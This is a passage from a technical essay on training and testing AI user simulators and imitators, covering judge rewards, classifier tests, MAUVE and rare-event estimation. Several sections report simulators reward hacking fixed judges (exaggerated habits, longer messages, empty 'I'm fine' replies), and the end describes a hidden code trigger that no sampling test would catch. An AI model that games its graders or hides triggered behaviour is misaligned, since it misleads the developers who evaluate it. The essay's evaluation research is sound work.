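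An imitator can be judged more human than real people by being more typical than they are. Suppose a person answers directly 70% of the time, asks a question 25% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. Suppose also that raters find direct answers the most human and refusals the least, and choose at random between two replies of the same kind. An imitator that always answers directly, and so never asks a question or refuses, would win half of the 70% of comparisons where the person also answers directly and all of the other 30%, for a win rate of 65%.

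Wang and colleagues were aware that a simulator could seem more human than the humans, and saw this happen in early experiments. They treated it as a sign of reward hacking and capped the reward. For a rating *s*, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

so a simulator gains nothing by raising its rating from 5 to 7, for example by exaggerating the user's habits. But a rating of 5 still earns 0.67, more than the 0.5 for a rating of 4, so the simulator is still rewarded for looking slightly more human than the person.

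A lower cap would not solve this. Suppose the judge shares the raters' preferences and gives a 6 for a win, a 2 for a loss and a 4 for a tie. The average rewards are then:

| | No cap | Cap at 5 | Cap at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Always answers directly | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The cap reduces the reward for winning but not the penalty for losing, and a perfect imitator loses whenever it gives one of the person's less typical replies.

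The underlying problem is that the judge never changes, so the simulator would score highest by always giving the best-rated reply, as it would against a frozen discriminator. The only part of the reward that discouraged this was a small penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. If one reply earned 0.01 more than another, full optimisation at that penalty weight would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000 in favour of the higher-scoring reply, ignoring GRPO's rescaling. Training stopped after three passes over the data, so the simulator may have been far from fully optimised.

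Others have retrained the judge to avoid this. *DIAL* (2025) starts with a simulator trained by supervised learning on real users' conversations. It then trains a new discriminator on each new version of the simulator, aiming for a simulator that discriminators can't tell from real users except by guessing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) first tried a small fixed discriminator, but within 75 steps its simulators had reached the maximum reward by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations. The paper proposed retraining the discriminator at regular intervals to fix this.

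### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is in what the judges rewarded. A similarity judge compares a reply with what the person actually said, although they might have said many other things. A judge of indistinguishability can accept any reply that would suit the person. This seems to have mattered in chat, where the indistinguishability reward did better than supervised training and the similarity reward did not.

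It can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity reward won about half its comparisons for Wang and colleagues and none for Gandhi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' June study had several protections that Gandhi and colleagues' January study lacked. Its simulators had already trained on real replies before training on the reward began. It penalized replies much longer or shorter than the real one, which blocks the most common trick. Its main judge was also about 130 times the size of the January study's. Gandhi and colleagues noted that their models' tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. Their result is therefore strong evidence against training on a small judge, but much weaker evidence against judges in general.

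The June study was also a poor test of likelihood. Wang and colleagues dropped the part of the January method that trains the model directly to give the real reply after each trace, because their runs were more stable without it. Their version could only learn to write traces that made the real reply likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this version below the two judge-trained simulators, so they did not show it to human raters.

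Raters saw only one likelihood-trained simulator, the first-stage model, which had trained on 3,272 chat replies and 4,264 Reddit replies. The judge-trained simulators started from that model and then trained on another 4,174 chat replies and 4,737 Reddit replies. Some of their advantage over supervised training may come from the extra data. A fairer comparison would have continued supervised training on those additional replies. The comparison between the two judge rewards in chat (57% against 50%) does not have this problem, because both used the same data.

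Raters also answered different questions. In January they chose the more appropriate reply to a stranger's conversation, and in June they chose the reply that fitted a person whose history they had just read. Supervised training still scored similarly, with 47% in January and 49% in chat in June. The ideal score for fidelity is 50%, and both results are closer to it than the 57% that looked best.

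### Other ways to train a user simulator

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used likelihood to train UserLM on far more data. They started from Llama3-8b-Base and used the users' side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT, which gave over a million training examples. Given a brief summary of what the user wants, UserLM writes the user's messages and determines when to stop. It predicted real users' messages far better than models trained as assistants did. A detector of machine-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for those of GPT-4o playing a user.

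Naous and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as an assistant, helping simulated users with mathematics and programming. The assistant succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when GPT-4o also played the user and in 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower figure more realistic. But UserLM added its own demands far more often than GPT-4o did, and no real users did these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the extra difficulty real users would have caused.

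*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe the person's likely state of mind, such as their stance, goal or emotion. A judge scores each description against the person's real reply, and the reward combines these scores with the similarity of the model's own reply to the real one. Across six sets of real comments, reviews, emails and chats, HumanLM scored 13.2% on judged similarity, ordinary reinforcement learning on a similarity reward scored 10.3%, and supervised models scored lowest.

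Like the probability reward described earlier, a similarity score is biased against supervised models, because a model that always gives the person's most common kind of reply matches the record more often than a perfect imitator does. However, Wu and colleagues found that supervised models often took the opposite side from the person they were imitating, which is a real failure of imitation when that person's opinion is clear from their history.

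For HumanLM, 111 people also replied to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of their reply. HumanLM's version was the most similar to their own for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Neither of the other two was a supervised model, so this study doesn't show how people rate likelihood training by comparison either.

*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used both next-token prediction and judge rewards. Training an 8-billion-parameter model by next-token prediction on 21.4 million interactions greatly improved its predictions of human replies, but its judged similarity fell on four of HumanLM's six data sets. Later training on judge rewards raised the scores on all six, but only after Zhou and colleagues changed the scoring and added rewards for matching the real reply's length and wording. Before these changes, a judge that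 deducted points for mistakes had taught the model to reply "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", since a reply with almost no content contains few mistakes.

### Whether the replies vary enough

Neither of the two main studies measured how much a simulator's replies vary in the same situation. Wang and colleagues generated a single reply per conversation, so a simulator that always gave the same reply would have scored as well as one that varied. They also sampled at temperatures of 0.6 in chat and 0.4 on Reddit, which reduces variety however the simulator was trained.

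The January study provides indirect evidence, because a model's log-probability score drops sharply if the model loses any kind of reply found in the recorded conversations. By this measure, likelihood training retained much more of what people say than judge training did. Wang and colleagues don't report log-probability for their simulators, but they could calculate it with little work by sampling several traces for each held-out reply and averaging the probabilities that the simulator gives the reply across those traces.

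Naous and colleagues measured variety with an index that rises as two opening messages share fewer words. UserLM scored 94.6, real users 94.0 and GPT-4o 74.4. The openings came from different requests, so the scores reflect variety across users more than variety in one situation. In a separate test with ten conversations per task, UserLM's wording varied much more than GPT-4o's, but there was no human figure for comparison.

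*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes loss of variety as a recurring finding in simulators built from models trained to follow instructions. It recommends starting from base models, which have only learned to continue text. UserLM started from a base model, but both of the main studies started from instruction-trained models, which may have lost some variety before either reward was applied.

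## How to test a finished imitator

A win rate or a log-probability cannot show on its own that an imitator is faithful, so a developer needs several tests that miss different errors. The table compares five tests, listed in a sensible order for running them, against the five ways an imitator can differ from the person. "Hidden differences" are those that no available observer can detect, and "drift" means errors that appear only in situations the imitator itself has caused.

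| Test | Added behaviour | Omitted behaviour | Wrong frequencies | Hidden differences | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | Barely | Yes | Only relative to another model | Partly | No |
| Freshly trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only on long runs |
| Human Turing test | If raters notice it | Rarely | Rarely | No | Only on whole conversations |
| Comparison of frequencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only on long runs |
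| Long runs, compared by classifier or by frequencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every "yes" assumes that the behaviour is common enough to turn up in the test sample.

### Keeping the tests separate from the training

Training can raise the measure it optimises without making the imitator more faithful. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared methods that give a language model a persona and have it play an airline or shop customer. One method, PPol, had tuned its personas with a list of behavioural features. It scored 0.89 on a human-likeness measure built from the same list, while their own method, CUE, scored 0.57.

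They also checked whether an AI agent succeeded as often with the simulated customers as with real ones, where its success rate was 61%. The rate with PPol's customers was off by 34 percentage points, compared with 12 for CUE's and 21 for customers played by the same language model with no persona.

A likelihood-trained imitator most needs tests that examine its own output. An adversarially trained imitator needs a likelihood test, if its probabilities can be computed, and a test with a new classifier, because it has already learned to fool the one used in training.

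Choosing among saved versions of a model by their test results also tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. If a developer measures a classifier's accuracy against 20 equally good versions, with 1,000 test responses for each, the lowest accuracy will be about 3 percentage points closer to chance than the true accuracy. The final test therefore needs responses that weren't used in training or selection.

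### Likelihood and a fresh classifier

Held-out likelihood is the easiest test to run, and it penalises an imitator for omitting any recorded behaviour, even behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer should also sort the losses by kind of response, because an average can hide a high loss on a rare kind. As the noise mixture showed, the test is nearly useless for detecting behaviour that the imitator adds.

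It also doesn't account for how the developer samples from the network. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that the network and the sampling method together determine the distribution of the text. An imitator that will run at a temperature of 0.6 should therefore produce its test samples at 0.6.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the classifier test:

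1. Collect equal numbers of responses from the person and the imitator, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a new classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do as well.

If the two distributions match, the classifier's accuracy on *n* test responses is roughly normal, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 responses, a classifier that is guessing scores above 52.6% one time in twenty. The best possible classifier is right 52.5% of the time against imitator A, which never refuses, or imitator B, which does something alien 5% of the time. A test with 1,000 responses and a cutoff of 52.6% would therefore miss either imitator slightly more than half the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, an 80% chance of catching them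 needs about 2,500 test responses, plus the responses needed to train the classifier.

The classifier's most confident decisions distinguish omissions from additions, which its accuracy alone doesn't do. The imitator rarely or never produces the kinds of responses that the classifier confidently attributes to the person, and those it confidently attributes to the machine are likely additions.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) warns that a classifier can tell generated samples from real ones by one trivial feature, such as a barely visible flaw in generated images. In text, a habit of putting two spaces after a full stop would be enough. The developer can remove the feature from both the human and the imitator's text and retrain the classifier. Accuracy near 50% may mean only that the classifier was too weak to detect the remaining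 differences.

### Human and machine judges

Turing's original test had a human baseline. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that he asked whether a questioner would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. The often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction. A faithful imitator of one person must meet a higher standard than a human impersonator. It should win about half the time, rather than the 57% of the time that Wang and colleagues reported.

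*TRACER* (2026) showed annotators pairs of dialogues with the same user profile, one from a real user and one from a simulator. Annotators picked out the real user over 98% of the time against general language models, 61.8% against a simulator with supervised training only, and 49.5% against the final model. With 500 independent judgments, the last result would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the true rate could be as high as about 54%.

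People who see one reply at a time are good at noticing a strange reply, but they can't tell when a kind of reply is missing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* makes this objection to pairwise Turing tests and proposes a classifier that compares whole distributions of responses. A simpler improvement is to show raters many responses from one source. The person in the earlier example refuses 5% of the time, so 92% of batches of 50 would contain a refusal. A rater who attributed every batch with a refusal to the person, and the rest to imitator A, would be right 96% of the time. With batches of ten, the rater would be right 70% of the time.

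Language models are cheaper judges, but their ratings depend heavily on the question they are asked. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), language-model judges ranked gpt-4o-mini first and Gemma last on single turns, while newly trained classifiers reversed that order. The judges also rated real conversations below some models' conversations, especially for coherence. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity of writing style, but a judge could still tell its conversations from human ones about 92% of the time. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained as a simulator, scored lower on style but was slightly harder to detect, at about 89%.

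### Precision, recall and MAUVE

A comparison of frequencies asks how often the person and the imitator do each kind of thing. Sajjadi and colleagues split each distribution into a shared part, μ, and a remainder:

$$p=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_p,\qquad q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_q$$

The imitator misses the remainder ν<sub>*p*</sub> and adds ν<sub>*q*</sub>. If such a split exists, the imitator has precision α at recall β. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, which form a curve.

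The curve matters when the imitator does all the right things at the wrong rates. In an earlier example, the person answered directly 70% of the time, asked a question 25% and refused 5%, while the imitator's rates were 60%, 35% and 5%. That imitator's precision is only 86% at a recall of 100%, and its recall is 71% at a precision of 100%. Precision and recall are equal at 90%.

*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) connects these curves to a classifier's errors. Where precision equals recall, both equal the best possible classifier's error rate on human responses plus its error rate on machine responses. A real classifier makes at least as many errors, so the sum of its two error rates is an upper limit on that value. If a fresh classifier is right 80% of the time, precision and recall can't both exceed 40%.

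Nobody knows *p* and *q* for whole images or letters, so Sajjadi and colleagues compare how often each kind of image appears. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups the lists into 20 clusters, and they compare how each source's images are spread across the clusters. They tested this on photographs from known classes, using five classes as the real data. A set with only four of those classes had lower recall, and a set with a sixth class added had lower precision. A standard single-number score gave the two sets similar ratings.

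The distinction also matters for current user simulators. Kantharuban and Mueller compared the writing style of simulated and real conversations, counting two conversations as neighbours if their styles were within a fixed distance. They found that 81% of CUE's conversations had a human neighbour, more than for any other method, but only 69% of human conversations had a CUE neighbour. For the likelihood-trained UserLM, 78% of human conversations had a UserLM neighbour, but at most 67% of UserLM's conversations had a human neighbour.

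MAUVE applies the same idea to text. Pillutla and colleagues took 5,000 machine passages and a set of human ones, used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and grouped the lists into 500 clusters. They compared each source's distribution over the clusters with a mixture of the two, λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*, for every λ between 0 and 1, because comparing the sources directly can give an infinite KL divergence when a cluster contains passages from only one of them. Plotting the results gives a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score, which is 1 for identical distributions.

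On MAUVE, one GPT-2 network scored 0.02 when it always chose the most likely token, 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Text that began with random words and then continued to match the perplexity of human writing scored 0.06. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking of how human the text seemed.

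The preference for nucleus sampling is a concern for fidelity, because that method excludes much of what people write. The score can fail to reflect this because each cluster pools many different passages and can keep its share while losing the rarer ones. The single score also doesn't show the direction of an error. For example, imitators A and B both score about 0.97 when each kind of response has its own cluster.

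Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that MAUVE's success comes from its clusters, not its special divergence. Older divergences may work as well or better on the same clusters. A developer can therefore calculate forward and reverse KL from the clusters, with smoothing for empty ones, to measure omissions and additions separately. The choice of embedding still matters, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results with representations based on short word sequences.

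### Twenty-four simulators against real users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) applied this method to 24 simulators of people who use AI assistants. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had every simulator pursue the same goals. A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave context and reacted to answers. The researchers embedded these descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters, and compared how often each cluster occurred among real and simulated users.

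The table gives some of the Jensen–Shannon divergences, where lower is better and the maximum is 0.693.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, opinion version | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Two samples of 5,000 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.025 over 500 clusters by chance, so the real users' scores are about as low as the method allows. At least 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding conversations and 67% of its writing conversations would have to move to other clusters to match the real frequencies.

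The two trained 8-billion-parameter simulators did about as well as the best general models. UserLM had the lowest score on writing, but it had been trained on the collection that the test conversations came from. On coding, its reverse KL (0.388) was higher than its forward KL (0.328), which suggests that it added behaviour more than it omitted it. Naous and colleagues noticed one such addition, extra demands.

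On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions. It failed to reproduce terse, businesslike and commanding users, and it invented friendliness, thanks and formal greetings. Most simulators resembled one another, so mixing two helped only when their behaviour differed. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM for each conversation lowered the writing score to 0.401.

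Some of the gap may arise because the real users had talked to ChatGPT while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people behave differently with different assistants. The comparison between groups of real users does not include this change. The gap also depends heavily on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, which they attributed to shared vocabulary and subject matter.

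In one check of the descriptions, people shown three of them picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time. In another, a simple classifier separated real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. But the classifier used the same descriptions, so it is not an independent test.

The study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and its only Claude model was Haiku 4.5. Larger models were not consistently better within the Qwen and Llama families, so stronger models may not have closed the gap.

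### Human style lost in post-training

Most of these simulators had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On writing, Mehri and colleagues measured a score of 0.557 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and 0.609 for its post-trained version. The comparison covers one pair of models on one task, and they call it preliminary.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) give broader evidence in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, then measured the length of the runs of words that also occurred in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the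 longest runs, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models.

AI-text detectors showed a much larger difference. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models', while GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. The researchers had first filtered out the base models' incoherent continuations, which favored them. A low flag rate is also weak evidence of fidelity, because the detector may have been trained on little text from base models.

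Anand and colleagues also estimated the average difference between each pair's internal activations and removed that component from the post-trained model's activations during generation. For 8 of 11 models, Pangram's flag rate fell by 73 to 98 points. One small change can defeat a fixed detector, so a developer should train a new classifier on the changed model's output before concluding that the model writes more like a person.

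### Long runs

These tests expose drift only if the imitator has been acting on its own outputs. The developer should let it run for as long as it will in use, then apply the classifier and the frequency comparison separately to early, middle and late stretches. Each stretch should be compared with human material from the same point in a conversation, since people also grow tired or curt. If the classifier distinguishes the imitator from humans with 55% accuracy early on and 75% later, the imitator is drifting.

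Pillutla and colleagues found that GPT-2's MAUVE scores fell steadily as passages grew to 1,024 tokens, while a likelihood-based measure stayed constant because it never used the generated text.

Another test compares how runs end with the imitator and with real people. On the airline and shop tasks, the AI agent's success rate with UserLM as the customer differed by 39 points from its rate with real people. With an untrained Llama model of the same size, the difference was 21 points. UserLM covers human style well despite its larger error here, so tests of style and tests of outcomes can't replace each other.

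If the person never faced a situation, the record contains nothing to compare the imitator's behavior with. The developer can ask the person what they would have done, as DAgger does during training, but only for a small number of cases.

### Rare acts

If an act has probability π, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent samples is (1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the exact upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials:

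$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because −log 0.05 is 2.996, which is close to 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove that a treatment is harmless.

| Samples without the act | 95% upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

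Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. After three million samples without the act, an imitator that responds a billion times a day could still perform it 1,000 times a day. If the program that checks the samples misses half the instances, the upper limit on the act's rate after *n* clean samples doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

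Fidelity also depends on how often the person does the same thing, which is harder to establish. Someone who writes 100 messages a day would need 82 years to write three million. A developer might therefore be able to show that an imitator almost never does something, but not that the person does it even less often.

Other methods try to predict rare acts that plain sampling may miss. Jones and colleagues calculate each query's probability of producing the act, even when the act doesn't occur, and extrapolate from the highest values. When they used a test of 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse cases. They assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

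*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If there are nine stages towards an act, and one in ten responses at each stage gets through to the next, the act has a probability of one in a billion, and a few thousand samples per stage could be enough to estimate it. The method requires a score that rises as a response gets closer to the act. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that many bad acts have no such score because, for example, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't.

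Xun and colleagues wanted to study what rare responses look like as well as how common they are. For each of 20 prompts, they drew 50 million responses from a small model, enough for about 500 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses. None of the shortcuts they tested used little compute and also produced examples faithful to the real ones.

No finite sample can show that a probability is exactly zero, so no sampling test can establish that the reverse KL is finite. More samples also can't expose a message encrypted in the imitator's output if no available observer has the key. And samples cover only the situations the tester thought to include. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like the person until a message contains a particular ten-letter code. A random ten-letter string has a 1 in 141 trillion chance of matching that code, so the imitator would almost certainly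 pass every test described here.
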